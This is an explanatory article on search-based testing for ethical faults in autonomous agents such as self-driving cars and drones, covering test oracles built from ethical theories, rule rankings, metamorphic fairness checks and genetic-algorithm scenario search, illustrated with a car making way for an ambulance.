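# Search-based test generation for finding ethical faults in autonomous agents

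## What an ethical fault is and how search can find one

Search-based test generation can find ethical faults in autonomous agents, which are systems such as cars, drones and care robots that act without a person approving each step. A program searches a simulator for situations in which the agent's choice breaks a stated ethical model. The method borrows from safety testing, where engineers have long searched simulators for situations in which a car crashes. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues proposed doing the same for ethics in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper from King's College London.

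The running example is a self-driving car in city traffic. One of the car's functions responds to emergency vehicles, using vehicle-to-vehicle communication to learn an approaching ambulance's position and speed. The car can easily make way on a wide road, but on a narrow one it may have to break a traffic rule, damage another vehicle, or hit the kerb or a person to let the ambulance past. Delaying the ambulance, however, may harm the patient inside.

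Most of the vocabulary of the field fits into this one case. The car is the *agent*, and because its choices are on trial it is also the *system under test*. A *percept* is a piece of information that reaches the agent from outside, such as the ambulance's position. An *action* is what the agent does in response: brake, pull over, hold its lane. Testers usually treat the agent as a black box, which means that they feed percepts in and watch the actions that come out, without looking at the code. A *scenario* is one test case, made up of a starting situation and the events that the agent will perceive. (Usage varies here. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) keeps "scenario" for the run that results and calls the input a test case.)

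To judge the car, the tester needs an *ethical model*, an explicit statement of which actions or outcomes are better or worse. Akintunde and colleagues give the car three duties: respect human lives, give way to ambulances, and do not damage other cars. These duties can conflict, so the model also ranks them, with respecting human lives first and avoiding damage to other cars last. An action is *ethically charged* if the model gives it a positive or negative value. Under this model, blocking an ambulance is ethically charged, but switching on the radio is not.

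The *test oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a test passed or failed. It compares what the car did with the best thing it could have done instead. A car that blocks the ambulance to avoid possible damage to another vehicle fails, but one that blocks it to avoid killing or seriously injuring a pedestrian passes. An *ethical fault* is therefore a defect that makes the agent choose an action worse, by the ethical model, than one it could have chosen. Someone whose ethical model puts undamaged cars above punctual ambulances will find different faults in the same car.

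### Ethical faults, crashes and unfairness

A car can have an ethical fault without ever crashing, such as when it stays in front of an ambulance to protect a stranger's bumper. Nor does every crash reveal an ethical fault. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash occasionally even when every sensor, component and algorithm works perfectly, and that only the decisions before certain crashes have a moral component.

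In an ordinary crash fault, a car fails to detect a pedestrian and hits her. The defect is serious, but the car never compared possible actions. Testers already search for such cases. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes a competition entry that generated scenarios to make Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, violate its safety requirements.

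*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an ethical fault. The tests make a collision unavoidable by giving the car a high initial speed, such as 100 km/h, and then check what it hits. In one scenario, a pedestrian and a boar stood on a zebra crossing, and the driving system built into the simulator (VIRES VTD, a commercial-grade product) hit the pedestrian. Under a model that puts human life above animal life, hitting the pedestrian instead of the boar was a fault, although the crash itself was not, since the car could not have stopped. This single case doesn't show how often such faults occur or what caused this one. The driving system may have been unable to tell a boar from a person, in which case the defect is in its perception rather than its priorities. Tang and colleagues leave that question to a later analysis of the separate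 modules.

Group unfairness is different again, because it appears in rates rather than in any single choice. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the perception models in driving systems failed to detect children at a rate 20.14% higher than for adults. One missed child doesn't prove such a difference, so a tester has to count misses over many cases.

The boundary is not always sharp, because an ethical model can require equal treatment. Tang and colleagues use such a model and run pairs of scenarios that differ only in an attribute such as age or gender. If the car behaves differently within a pair, they count that as an ethical fault, so one pair of runs is enough to expose it.

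### How the search works

Search-based testing treats finding a scenario that reveals a fault as an optimisation problem. The tester first describes a scenario as a list of adjustable numbers: how far behind the ambulance is, how fast it approaches, how wide the gap beside the parked cars is, and when a cyclist pulls out. A program generates a few dozen versions of this list with random values, and a simulator runs each version with the agent driving.

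A *fitness function* then gives each run a score, which the search tries to raise or lower. For the ambulance, the score might be the number of seconds the car delayed it while there was a harmless way to avoid doing so. The program keeps the scenarios with the best scores and makes new ones from them, either by slightly changing a value (the cyclist leaves half a second earlier) or by combining the traffic of one scenario with the timing of another. It runs and scores the new scenarios, and repeats this process until it has found enough failures or used up its computing time.

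A graded score lets the search do better than random guessing. A two-second delay may not count as a failure, but it scores higher than no delay, and a few rounds of small changes may turn two seconds into ten. If every harmless run scored the same, the search would have no basis for choosing which runs to change.

Search-based testing is well established outside ethics. In his talk *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Mousavi (2023), who co-wrote the King's proposal, describes earlier work to catch diesel cars that cheat. He and others learned a model of a car's behaviour from exhaust-sensor data, then searched for the driving pattern that produced the highest emissions within the constraints of a test. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists applications to cars, drones and robots,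 including a generator of virtual roads that tests whether a car keeps its lane. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a public tool for the driving simulator CARLA that keeps the search engine, the scenario runner and the driving system separate, so that a tester can replace one without rebuilding the others.

Random sampling is simpler than search, but it can easily miss ethical conflicts because they require several conditions to occur together. Suppose the ambulance conflict requires an ambulance behind, no room ahead, a parked car on one side and a pedestrian on the other. If each condition holds independently in one random scenario out of ten, all four hold together in one out of 10,000. A thousand random runs would then have slightly less than a 10% chance of producing the conflict at least once, and a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. These odds are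 made up, but testers with limited budgets are familiar with the problem. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), who present *SEED-SET*, a method for the ethical testing of systems such as power-grid controllers, say that naive random sampling wastes evaluations and "often misses key test cases".

Writing scenarios by hand also fails because it can cover only a small fraction of the possible situations. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which uses human feedback to train the ethical component of a self-driving car, relies on 200 scenarios that follow a codebook, with 40 of them kept back for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as speeds, passenger counts and the number of pedestrians in each direction the car could take. Even if every number could take only two values, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. The paper acknowledges the scale as a limitation but describes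 the codebook as covering the key dimensions. The codebook may well cover the dimensions its writers had in mind, but it will not include conflicts that nobody foresaw.

Generating scenarios automatically does little to find ethical faults without an ethical target. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) found that most generators built on two popular families of image-producing networks leave out variety among vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians who step out where they should not. It warns of test suites that are "technically diverse but ethically incomplete".

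### The proposed architecture

Akintunde and colleagues make the search part of a larger cycle that starts from the ethical model. The model can come from laws and guidelines, or from examples of good and bad behaviour supplied by *stakeholders*. These are the people or groups whom the agent affects and whose ethical judgment the tests should reflect.

A test generator takes the ethical model and the system under test as input and uses search to produce scenarios. The agent runs through each scenario, and the test system records a trace of what it did. A component the paper calls the conformance analyser then applies the oracle to each trace and gives it a pass or a fail.

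Stakeholders then review a selection of the tests, including both passes and failures, and mark those whose verdict they reject. For example, the analyser might pass a car that scraped three parked vehicles to save the ambulance one second, because the model ranks ambulances above vehicle damage and doesn't account for the length of the delay. A stakeholder who finds this absurd marks the test, which becomes a counterexample to the model. A learning module adjusts the model to fit the counterexamples, and the cycle starts again. Stakeholders must see passes as well as failures because they would otherwise miss wrong verdicts like this one.

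The cycle ends when the stakeholders find no more counterexamples, which means they agree with the model's verdicts. The agent may still fail tests at that stage, as the paper points out, but the stakeholders agree that it should fail them. Their agreement covers only the tests they saw, so much depends on which tests are chosen. The paper asks for a selection that represents the agent's overall behaviour but gives no procedure for making one.

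Each stakeholder can run the cycle alone and end up with a different ethical model. Akintunde and colleagues do not try to settle who is right, but suggest that stakeholders use their test cases to negotiate with one another. They particularly have in mind groups with little power over how such systems are built, who could use the tool to write down their concerns and check a finished product against them.

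### Two goals for the search

The first goal is to find scenarios in which the agent's choice clearly and quickly shows that it has broken the ethical model. In the ambulance case, the search begins with situations where a rule of the road applies and the car has every opportunity to follow it, so a failure to give way would be a fairly clear violation. Under the proposal, the scenarios should also be diverse and cover the possible conflicts, for instance every pair of competing actions, because repeating one scenario with small changes would be of little use.

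The second goal is to check whether the ethical model itself is sound. To do this, the search tries to put the agent into an *ethical dilemma*, a scenario in which the model rates the best available actions as equal or nearly equal, or cannot rank them. For example, the agent can give way to the ambulance only by hitting another car, a kerb or a person.

The paper leaves mostly implicit why a dilemma should test the model, but the architecture suggests an answer. When two actions are close in the model's ranking, a small error can reverse their order, so stakeholders are most likely to object to a verdict in these scenarios, and their objections are informative. Mousavi's talk fits this reading, since its slide on scenario generation lists the aims as effective fault detection and useful material for engaging users.

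The first search looks for scenarios with a wide gap between what the agent did and the best thing it could have done, while the second looks for scenarios where the best options are almost equal, so a single fitness function could hardly serve both. The first search still depends on the second, because violating a bad model may not be a fault. For example, if the model gives too little weight to cyclists' safety, the test suite will fail cars for protecting them.

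LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers who use trolley-style problems to validate machines' decisions misapply a philosophical thought experiment and misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. This objection applies strongly to any test that poses a dilemma, fixes a correct answer in advance and certifies the machine that gives it. It applies less to the second search, which uses the dilemma to examine the ethical model and gives the result to people who may reject it. But the conformance analyser still issues a pass or a fail on every scenario, including dilemmas, and treating those verdicts as a score for the car would be open to LaCroix's objection.

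### What exists so far

The 2023 paper reports no experiment, so it has no simulator runs, fault counts or comparison of search with random sampling. Akintunde and colleagues published it as a 13-page chapter in the collection *Applicable Formal Methods for Safe Industrial Products* and call it an initial proposal. They said they would fill in the framework with concrete algorithms for autonomous vehicles and were developing a simulation environment to run the scenarios and show them to stakeholders. In a talk on 3 March 2023, Mousavi also presented the project as ongoing joint work.

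Searches by topic and author found no published version of that vehicle implementation. The first author's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, is titled *Michael Akintunde* and listed one later paper, from 2024, on trust between agents. An implementation may still exist in a co-author's later work or in a student thesis (the slides credit one by Elisabeth Halvorsen at King's), but none has been found.

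Other groups have run ethical tests in simulators without building the King's architecture. Tang and colleagues tested the driving system described above, and Parashar and colleagues tested power allocation, firefighting by drones and the design of traffic routes. Much of the evidence on searching a simulator for an agent's failures comes from safety testing, where a tester can recognise a crash without an ethical model.

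## How a test decides that a choice was wrong

A test oracle can fail a car's choice only by comparing it with a better one. Akintunde and colleagues wrote three templates for this comparison, one for each major family of ethical theory. Deontological ethics judges an act by duties, consequentialism by its results, and virtue ethics by how a good person would behave. A tester picks a template and fills in the values.

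### The three templates

In the deontological template, a test passes if

$$Obj(\text{ideal after } \alpha) - Obj(a \text{ after } \alpha) \le \varepsilon$$

The test input, α, is a sequence of one or more percepts, such as a message from the ambulance followed by the sight of a parked car, and *a* is the last action the agent took in response. The function *Obj*, short for objective, gives each action a value. The ideal is the best action open to the agent after the same percepts. The tolerance, ε, is how far an action's value may fall below the ideal's before the oracle marks the action as a failure.

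In the paper, the values can come from any set with a defined distance between its members, not just numbers. The simplest example has three values, Forbidden, Neutral and Obligatory, with one unit between neighbours. With a tolerance below 1, an agent that does something forbidden fails if it had a neutral or obligatory option. If every option was forbidden, the distance is zero and the agent passes.

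The consequentialist template has the same shape:

$$Obj(\text{ideal after } \alpha, env) - Obj(\beta \text{ after } \alpha, env) \le \varepsilon$$

Here β is the whole sequence of actions the tester observed, and *env* is the environment, including the other road users. *Obj* now scores actions by their effects on that environment, using a weighted sum over everyone affected. In the ambulance case, the tester would estimate the harm to the patient, the car's passengers, other drivers and pedestrians, multiply each estimate by a weight, and add the results.

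The virtue template replaces the ideal action with an exemplary agent, which the paper calls a "robotic saint". The saint is a set *S* of behaviours, each of which pairs a sequence of percepts with a sequence of actions. The tester feeds percept sequences to the agent and collects its behaviours in a set *B*. The agent passes if

$$\forall b \in B\ \exists s \in S:\ dist(b,s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \forall s \in S\ \exists b \in B:\ dist(b,s) \le \varepsilon$$

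Everything the agent did must resemble something the saint does, and everything the saint does must resemble something the agent did. The formula printed in the paper repeats the first condition with the letters exchanged, but the text makes clear that the match must hold in both directions. A car tested only on empty roads could meet the first condition but fail the second, because the test suite never gave it a reason to do anything like making way for an ambulance.

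The paper also proposes a convergence oracle, which checks whether the agent matches the saint's behaviour more closely in longer runs than in shorter ones. For the car, the saint would be an idealised driver learned from driving logs, with accidents as negative examples. But a driver can avoid accidents for years without being morally ideal. The tester also has to decide which actions count as similar, so the distance measure still depends on value judgments.

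### The ambulance in numbers

Akintunde and colleagues assign a rough value to breaking each of the car's three duties: −1 for blocking the ambulance, −0.5 for damaging another car and −2 for hitting a person. An action that breaks no duty also needs a value, and 0 is the natural choice.

Suppose the car can make way only by scraping a parked vehicle. Making way is worth −0.5 and blocking is worth −1, so the ideal is to make way. A car that blocks falls short by −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, and fails at any tolerance below 0.5. If a pedestrian is standing where the parked vehicle was, making way is worth −2 and blocking becomes the ideal, so a car that blocks passes. The paper gives both verdicts without stating a tolerance, but they can both be correct only if the tolerance is below 0.5.

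With a tolerance of 0.6, the car may block the ambulance to spare a parked vehicle.

| What the car does | Value of its choice | Best available value | Shortfall | Tolerance 0.4 | Tolerance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the ambulance although the road is clear | −1 | 0 | 1 | fail | fail |
| Blocks it to avoid damaging a car | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | fail | pass |
| Blocks it to avoid hitting a pedestrian | −1 | −1 | 0 | pass | pass |
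| Makes way by hitting a pedestrian | −2 | −1 | 1 | fail | fail |
| Damages a car for no reason | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | fail | pass |

The last row shows a side effect the tester may not have wanted. The tester might choose a tolerance of 0.6 to be lenient with a car that hesitates to damage property, but a car that damages property for no reason would also pass, because the two shortfalls are equal. At a tolerance of 1, the car could run over a pedestrian to let the ambulance past and still pass the test.

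Some tolerance is still useful, because the values are rough and a car that falls slightly short has probably not revealed a defect. Mousavi leaves the choice of threshold to domain knowledge. How strict a threshold is depends on the scale of the values. If the tester doubled every value in the model, a tolerance of 0.6 would be as strict as 0.3 was before.

The verdict is just as sensitive to the values themselves. Mousavi's slides use a different set for the same example, with +1 for giving way and −1 each for killing someone and for damaging a car. If the oracle adds these values and counts blocking the ambulance as 0, killing a pedestrian to make way also scores 0. The numbers are surely only an illustration, but a tester who copied them would get an oracle that accepts killing the pedestrian.

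Finding the ideal action is harder than the example suggests. A person can list the options on a narrow street, but a real car chooses among endless combinations of steering and braking, and the result of each depends on how others react. Mousavi lists this as an open problem and suggests surrogate models, which are learned predictors that need less computation than the simulation they replace. The car will wrongly fail the test if the predictor assumes a swerve that its tyres could not hold, and a real fault will go undetected if the predictor overlooks an escape route.

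Mousavi's version of the formula also takes the absolute value of the difference, so a car that beat the estimated ideal by more than the tolerance would fail the test. The paper's formula does not have this problem.

### Duties that have a price

Many philosophers would not call the first template deontological. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes deontological theories as constraints on the actions an agent may take. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) likewise maximises utility only among the actions that satisfy the other ethical principles. Such a constraint rules out hitting the pedestrian, regardless of how many cars are damaged.

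The template, by contrast, gives hitting a pedestrian a finite value. If values add up, the template works much like a utility scale. Damaging four cars is then as bad as hitting one person, and an autonomous car that damages five cars to save the person fails the test if the tolerance is below 0.5. The paper doesn't say that deontological values add up, but the tester needs some rule for an action that breaks several duties at once, and adding is the obvious one.

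In the template's defence, a pure constraint gives no guidance when every option breaks a duty, and those are the scenarios an ethical test most needs to judge. Mousavi's slides also mention *prima facie* duties, which bind an agent unless a stronger duty overrides them. Weighted duties fit this idea much better than they fit absolute prohibitions.

A second weakness is that the template evaluates only the last action. Suppose the car speeds into a narrow street and, when the ambulance appears, picks the least bad option left. Its last action is ideal, so it passes the test, even though its speeding created the conflict. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022) gives a starker example, in which someone pushes a baby into a pond and then rescues it. The rescue is the best thing to do at that point, but the rescuer deserves blame for the whole episode.

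The consequentialist template does better here because it scores the whole sequence, including the push. But if the rescue adds more value than the push subtracts, an agent gets the best score by pushing babies into ponds. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* argues that combining utilities from several moments is difficult, and that even the more complex utility functions fail some simple requirements. A tester who wants to keep the deontological template can apply it after every action instead of only at the end. The speeding would then fail on its own, as long as the ethical model gives it a negative value.

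### Weights and strict rankings

A strict ranking of rules avoids the trade between cars and people. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a method, which they used to specify how nuTonomy's self-driving cars should behave. Each rule assigns a whole run, including what other road users did, a number for how badly the run violated the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid the crash should at least brake.

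If the rules have a single order of priority, two runs are compared on the top rule first, and on the next rule only if they tie. In the ambulance example, the first rule would be to avoid hitting people, the second to avoid blocking the ambulance, and the third to avoid damaging cars. A run that hits a person would therefore be worse than one that hits nobody, however many cars the second run damages.

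The values −2, −1 and −0.5 produce the same ranking as long as each duty counts only as kept or broken. Hitting a person scores −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for blocking the ambulance and damaging cars together. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses the general principle that each rule must weigh more than all the lower rules combined. With three rules, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because a run that keeps only the top rule scores 4, while one that keeps only the other two scores 3.

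A large weight stops working when violations come in degrees. Suppose one unit of harm to people weighs as much as 1,000 seconds of ambulance delay. A thousandth of a unit of harm then weighs as much as one second, so any longer delay outweighs it, and a larger weight only changes how much delay is needed. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites a mathematical result that no single real-valued score can represent a strict ranking over two continuous quantities. For every possible amount of harm, the score would need a separate stretch of the number line to order the possible delays. There are uncountably many amounts of harm, but only countably many stretches fit on the line without overlapping. The paper's own method uses a series of weighted sums in which the weights on lower priorities shrink towards zero, so it recovers the ranking only in the limit.

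A tester can avoid this by comparing runs rule by rule, without a total. Each rule then needs its own tolerance, and turning the verdict into a score that can guide a search takes extra work.

Under a strict ranking, any delay to the ambulance is worse than any damage to cars, so the test would pass a car that scrapes three parked vehicles to save the ambulance one second. The tester could count only delays above, say, ten seconds, but choosing that threshold is another value judgment.

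Rankings of this kind match human judgment fairly well on ordinary driving. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) compared a ranking of safety and traffic rules with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. The ranking agreed with people's combined preference in 80.9% of cases. The typical annotator agreed with that combined preference only about 84% of the time, so perfect agreement was unlikely. These were judgments about good driving in general, so they don't show that a ranking would do as well on ethical conflicts.

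The wording of a rule can also change an oracle's verdict on a choice, even when the oracle's ethical priorities stay the same. Chang and colleagues changed the rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it applied only to the centre of the car instead of the whole car. This reversed 69 preferences and changed which rule decided the comparison in 171 cases.

People also cared about who was responsible. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the ranking favoured swerving to give them more room. The annotators mostly wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Censi and colleagues account for responsibility by splitting the collision rule in two and giving avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that a third party causes. Their car then hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than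 swerving into an oncoming vehicle. But under a strict ranking, the car would also accept a terrible crash caused by someone else if that avoided a minor one that was its own fault, which many people would call an ethical fault.

The tester must also choose whether to compare the car with a perfect record or with the best it could have done. Chang and colleagues count a run as a counterexample if the car breaks at least one rule. Between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs met this criterion, depending on the scenarios and which of two driving agents they tested. This count helps locate violations, but it includes any run in which the car broke a minor rule to keep a more important one. Akintunde and colleagues subtract the value of the ideal action, so a car that did the best it could passes.

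### Choices that cannot be ranked

Rules don't all have to be ranked against each other. In another example by Censi and colleagues, a car comes up to an obstacle. It can stay behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its lane, or go around by a shorter or longer path that crosses the lane boundary. Getting past has the highest priority and taking a short path has the lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of obstacles rank between them, and neither has priority over the other.

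Under these rules, staying stuck is the worst option, and the longer detour is worse than the shorter one. Squeezing past and taking the shorter detour cannot be compared, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps. Squeezing past becomes the best choice if the tester ranks lane keeping above clearance, and the shorter detour becomes the best choice if the tester ranks clearance higher.

The templates work badly when two best options are incomparable, because they need a single ideal and a distance from it. Without a single ideal, ε cannot be applied. Mousavi lists partial orders among actions as a problem for the deontological oracle. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that values may often need several dimensions, which would make incomparable options more likely.

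A tester could instead pass every choice that no available alternative beats and fail the rest. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) does something similar when it trains driving agents on partly ranked objectives. Its algorithm goes through the objectives from the highest priority down and marks each pair of actions as dominated, dominating or incomparable. A lower objective cannot reverse a result settled by a higher one, and at least one action always remains undominated. An oracle built this way would be lenient, since two very different choices could both pass, but the leniency would come from priorities the tester deliberately left open.

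### One drone, several verdicts

Even when values are chosen carefully, the verdict can depend on the ethical theory used. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) worked through a thought experiment about a military drone ordered to destroy an enemy missile launcher, which is set to target an important ammunition factory. Before the drone can act, a missile flies towards a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

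They wrote formal versions of three ethical frameworks and applied each to both options:

| Framework | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with no priority between people and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, with people above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Doctrine of Double Effect | unacceptable | acceptable or unacceptable |

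The utilitarian model compares the good results of the two options, and then the bad ones, but only after someone has stated whether people matter more than goods. The deontological model evaluates only the nature of each decision. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that both decisions were good, so both are acceptable under this model.

The Doctrine of Double Effect, a principle that also appears in the laws of war, sets three conditions. The decision itself must not be bad, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the harm must be proportionate to the good. Shielding the civilians breaks the second condition, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving them. This result is odd, since most people would not mind losing the drone. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether a machine's sacrifice should be expected when a human life is at stake.

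The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the proportionality rule pairs harms with benefits. If each harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit, the option passes, because harm to the civilians is assumed to be proportionate to saving the factory. If each benefit must justify some harm, the option fails, because keeping the drone intact doesn't justify harming anyone.

A pass or fail therefore means that the choice agrees or disagrees with one model, including its rankings and its rules for combining them. A test result should come with the full model, so that someone who rejects the verdict can find the assumption they disagree with. Bonnemains and colleagues see this as a benefit of formal models, which make subjectivity easier to locate, though they don't remove it.

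Under the stricter version of double effect, both options are unacceptable. A drone that picks either one has not shown an ethical fault, because it had no better option. An oracle that failed every choice labelled "unacceptable" would fail the drone whatever it did. Undetermined verdicts also need their own category, because a pass would suggest that the choice was acceptable under the model. The tester can also use these verdicts to identify which priority is missing, and stakeholders may be able to supply it.

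### Checks that need no ideal answer

When stakeholders disagree too much, or give too few examples, for anyone to build a complete ethical model, Akintunde and colleagues suggest using *metamorphic properties*. A metamorphic check runs the agent in two related scenarios and compares the results. The tester only has to know how the change between the scenarios should affect the agent's choice, which is often much easier than knowing the right choice.

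The paired runs that Tang and colleagues use to check for equal treatment are a simple case:

$$r(s_1) = r(s_2)\ \text{and}\ p(s_1) \ne p(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(s_1) = \pi(s_2)$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scenarios, *r* stands for their ordinary features (such as speeds and positions), *p* for the protected attribute, and π for the car's recorded behaviour.

In one simulator scenario, the car is going too fast to stop, with a woman straight ahead and a girl in the left lane. Suppose the car swerves left and hits the girl. This alone doesn't show that it chose by age, because it may swerve left in every emergency. The tester therefore swaps the two pedestrians and runs the scenario again, which tests the car's choice without anyone having to decide whom it should hit. If the car swerves left again, this time hitting the woman, it passes because its behaviour hasn't changed. If it goes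 straight ahead and hits the girl again, it fails because its path depended on who was standing where.

Tang and colleagues report that the car tended to protect the adult and hit the child. The paper gives no counts and describes no run with the positions swapped, so the car might have tended to swerve left regardless of who was there.

Passing the check is weak evidence of good behaviour, since a car that always hits whoever is on the left treats people equally and would pass. A failure shows that something is wrong with the pair of choices, but not which choice was worse. Autonomous systems also vary from run to run, so a fair car could fail a test that requires identical behaviour. A more careful tester would run each version of the scenario many times and compare how often the car hits each person.

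Tang and colleagues also call their other three checks metamorphic, but each judges a single scenario. The car should be less likely to hit a human than an animal, should not hit more people than are in the emptier of two lanes, and should be more likely to hit pedestrians who break traffic rules than those who obey them. These are still partial oracles, because they cover only certain conflicts, but they depend on an opinion about who should be spared. The last check is especially open to dispute. To support it, Tang and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of respondents would hit a girl crossing at a red light rather than an elderly woman crossing at a green one.

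Testers can also derive metamorphic checks from written rules. *AutoMT* (2025) extracts these checks automatically from traffic rules, and in its evaluation three experts rated how well each check matched its rule. Ethical checks are harder to validate this way because the experts would first have to agree on the rule.

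## How the search builds scenarios that expose a violation

An oracle can evaluate only the runs it receives. In most runs a car never has to choose between duties, so the search has to build scenarios in which it must.

### Scenarios as lists of numbers

Testers were already using search to find difficult scenarios a decade before the King's proposal. In *Evolutionary testing of autonomous software agents* (2012), Nguyen and colleagues argued that autonomous agents are hard to test because their goals and knowledge can change, so they may react differently to the same input at different times. The researchers used evolutionary search to look for demanding test cases, including ones the developers would not have thought of, and reported that it found good test cases for two simulated agents.

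One agent that Nguyen and colleagues tested was a cleaning robot that had to collect rubbish in a limited time without bumping into anything. As Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) explain in *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems*, each test was a grid in which 1 marked a cell with an object and 0 marked an empty cell. The score was the closest the robot came to an obstacle. Kalboussi (2013), in *Preference-Based Many-objective Evolutionary Testing Generates Harder Test Cases for Autonomous Agents*, extended the method from two objectives to seven and let the tester emphasise some over others. This produced harder test cases, which is a result about robustness rather than ethics.

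A grid can describe a room but is poorly suited to a road. Humeniuk and colleagues wanted an encoding that would fit many kinds of agent, so their tool, AmbieGen, uses a table in which each column is one piece of the environment and each row is a property of those pieces. For a car that has to keep its lane, a column is a stretch of road with a type (straight, left or right), a length and a turning angle. For a robot crossing a room, a column is a strip of floor with one wall in it. For a thermostat, it is part of the day's heating schedule.

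Traffic scenarios need more parameters. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), a tool that searches for violations of traffic law, encodes the positions, speeds and types of the other road users, as well as obstacles, weather and time of day. The search can change only the starting point of the car under test, because the car drives itself from there.

The encoding limits which faults the search can find. AmbieGen's roads are flat, sunny and empty, so a car can leave its lane but cannot endanger anyone else. For an ethical test, the list needs at least one adjustable entry for every party in the ethical model. If it has none for pedestrians, the search will never build a scenario in which the car can make way for the ambulance only by hitting a pedestrian.

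### A score for violations

The deontological oracle passes a choice if its value is no more than ε below the value of the ideal action. Moving ε to the other side gives a score for a scenario *s*:

$$V(s) = Obj(\text{ideal after } \alpha) - Obj(a \text{ after } \alpha) - \varepsilon$$

Here α stands for the percepts the agent receives in *s*, and *a* for the action it chooses. A positive score means an ethical fault, and a higher score means a clearer one. Subtracting ε puts the border between pass and fail at zero without changing how scenarios rank. Akintunde and colleagues say that the objective should steer test generation as well as define the oracle. They give no formula for the steering, and this score is the simplest one that fits their oracle.

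The score works badly with the three ambulance values (−2, −1 and −0.5). If an action breaks at most one duty, the gap between the ideal and the choice can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Nearly every random scenario would have a gap of 0, so the score would not distinguish a near miss from an empty road. A pass/fail score is even worse because it has only two values. When nearly all scenarios score the same, selection picks parents at random, and the search does little better than random sampling.

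Measuring each duty by degree solves much of this problem. Suppose each second of delay to the ambulance lowers the duty's value by 0.1, down to −1 at ten seconds. A car that needlessly holds up the ambulance for two seconds still passes at a tolerance of 0.4, but it scores −0.2 instead of −0.4, and the search can use that difference to move toward a violation.

### One generation of the ambulance search

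The most common method for this cycle of scoring and changing scenarios is the *genetic algorithm*. It is described in terms taken from breeding, so the scenarios form a population in which parents produce children. The example below uses invented results and a tolerance of 0.4. Each scenario consists of four numbers: the ambulance's distance behind the car, its speed, the length of a free space at the kerb, and the moment when a cyclist rides past that space.

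| Scenario | Distance (m) | Speed (km/h) | Space (m) | Cyclist (s) | Delay caused (s) | Least harmless delay (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 40 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | −0.4 |
| D | 150 | 30 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Scenario C has by far the longest delay, but the car could do nothing about it because the space is too short. A search that maximised delay alone would choose C as a parent and produce streets where nobody could make way. The violation score gives C the same score as D, where the ambulance had no trouble.

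*Selection* comes first. Sun and colleagues draw one scenario from the better half of the population and one from the whole population, then keep whichever scores higher. This favours higher-scoring scenarios but still gives weaker ones some chance. Suppose selection picks A and B.

*Crossover* then cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the ends. If the cut comes after the second number, one child combines B's ambulance values with A's space and cyclist values (60, 55, 12, 9), and the other combines A's ambulance values with B's space and cyclist values (120, 40, 9, 4).

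*Mutation* changes a value slightly. In the first child, the cyclist passes after 7 seconds instead of 9. In the simulation, the car waits for the cyclist before pulling in, although it had time to pull in first. This delays the ambulance by 6 seconds when 1 second was possible, so the score is −0.1 − (−0.6) − 0.4 = 0.1, which indicates a fault. The second child causes a delay of 1 second where none was necessary, and scores −0.3.

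AmbieGen pools the parents and children and keeps the best scenarios. Here it keeps both children, A and B, and drops C and D. The next generation starts from scenarios with a close, fast ambulance, the conditions in which the problem appeared. Sun and colleagues ran 20 generations of 20 scenarios after an initial 20, so one search took 420 simulations.

### Traffic laws as graded formulas

Someone has to decide how to measure the degree to which each duty is met. This is easy for seconds of delay, but harder for duties with conditions and exceptions, which are common in traffic law. Sun and colleagues wrote Chinese traffic laws in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually within two time steps", and a standard way of turning each statement into a number, called its *robustness*.

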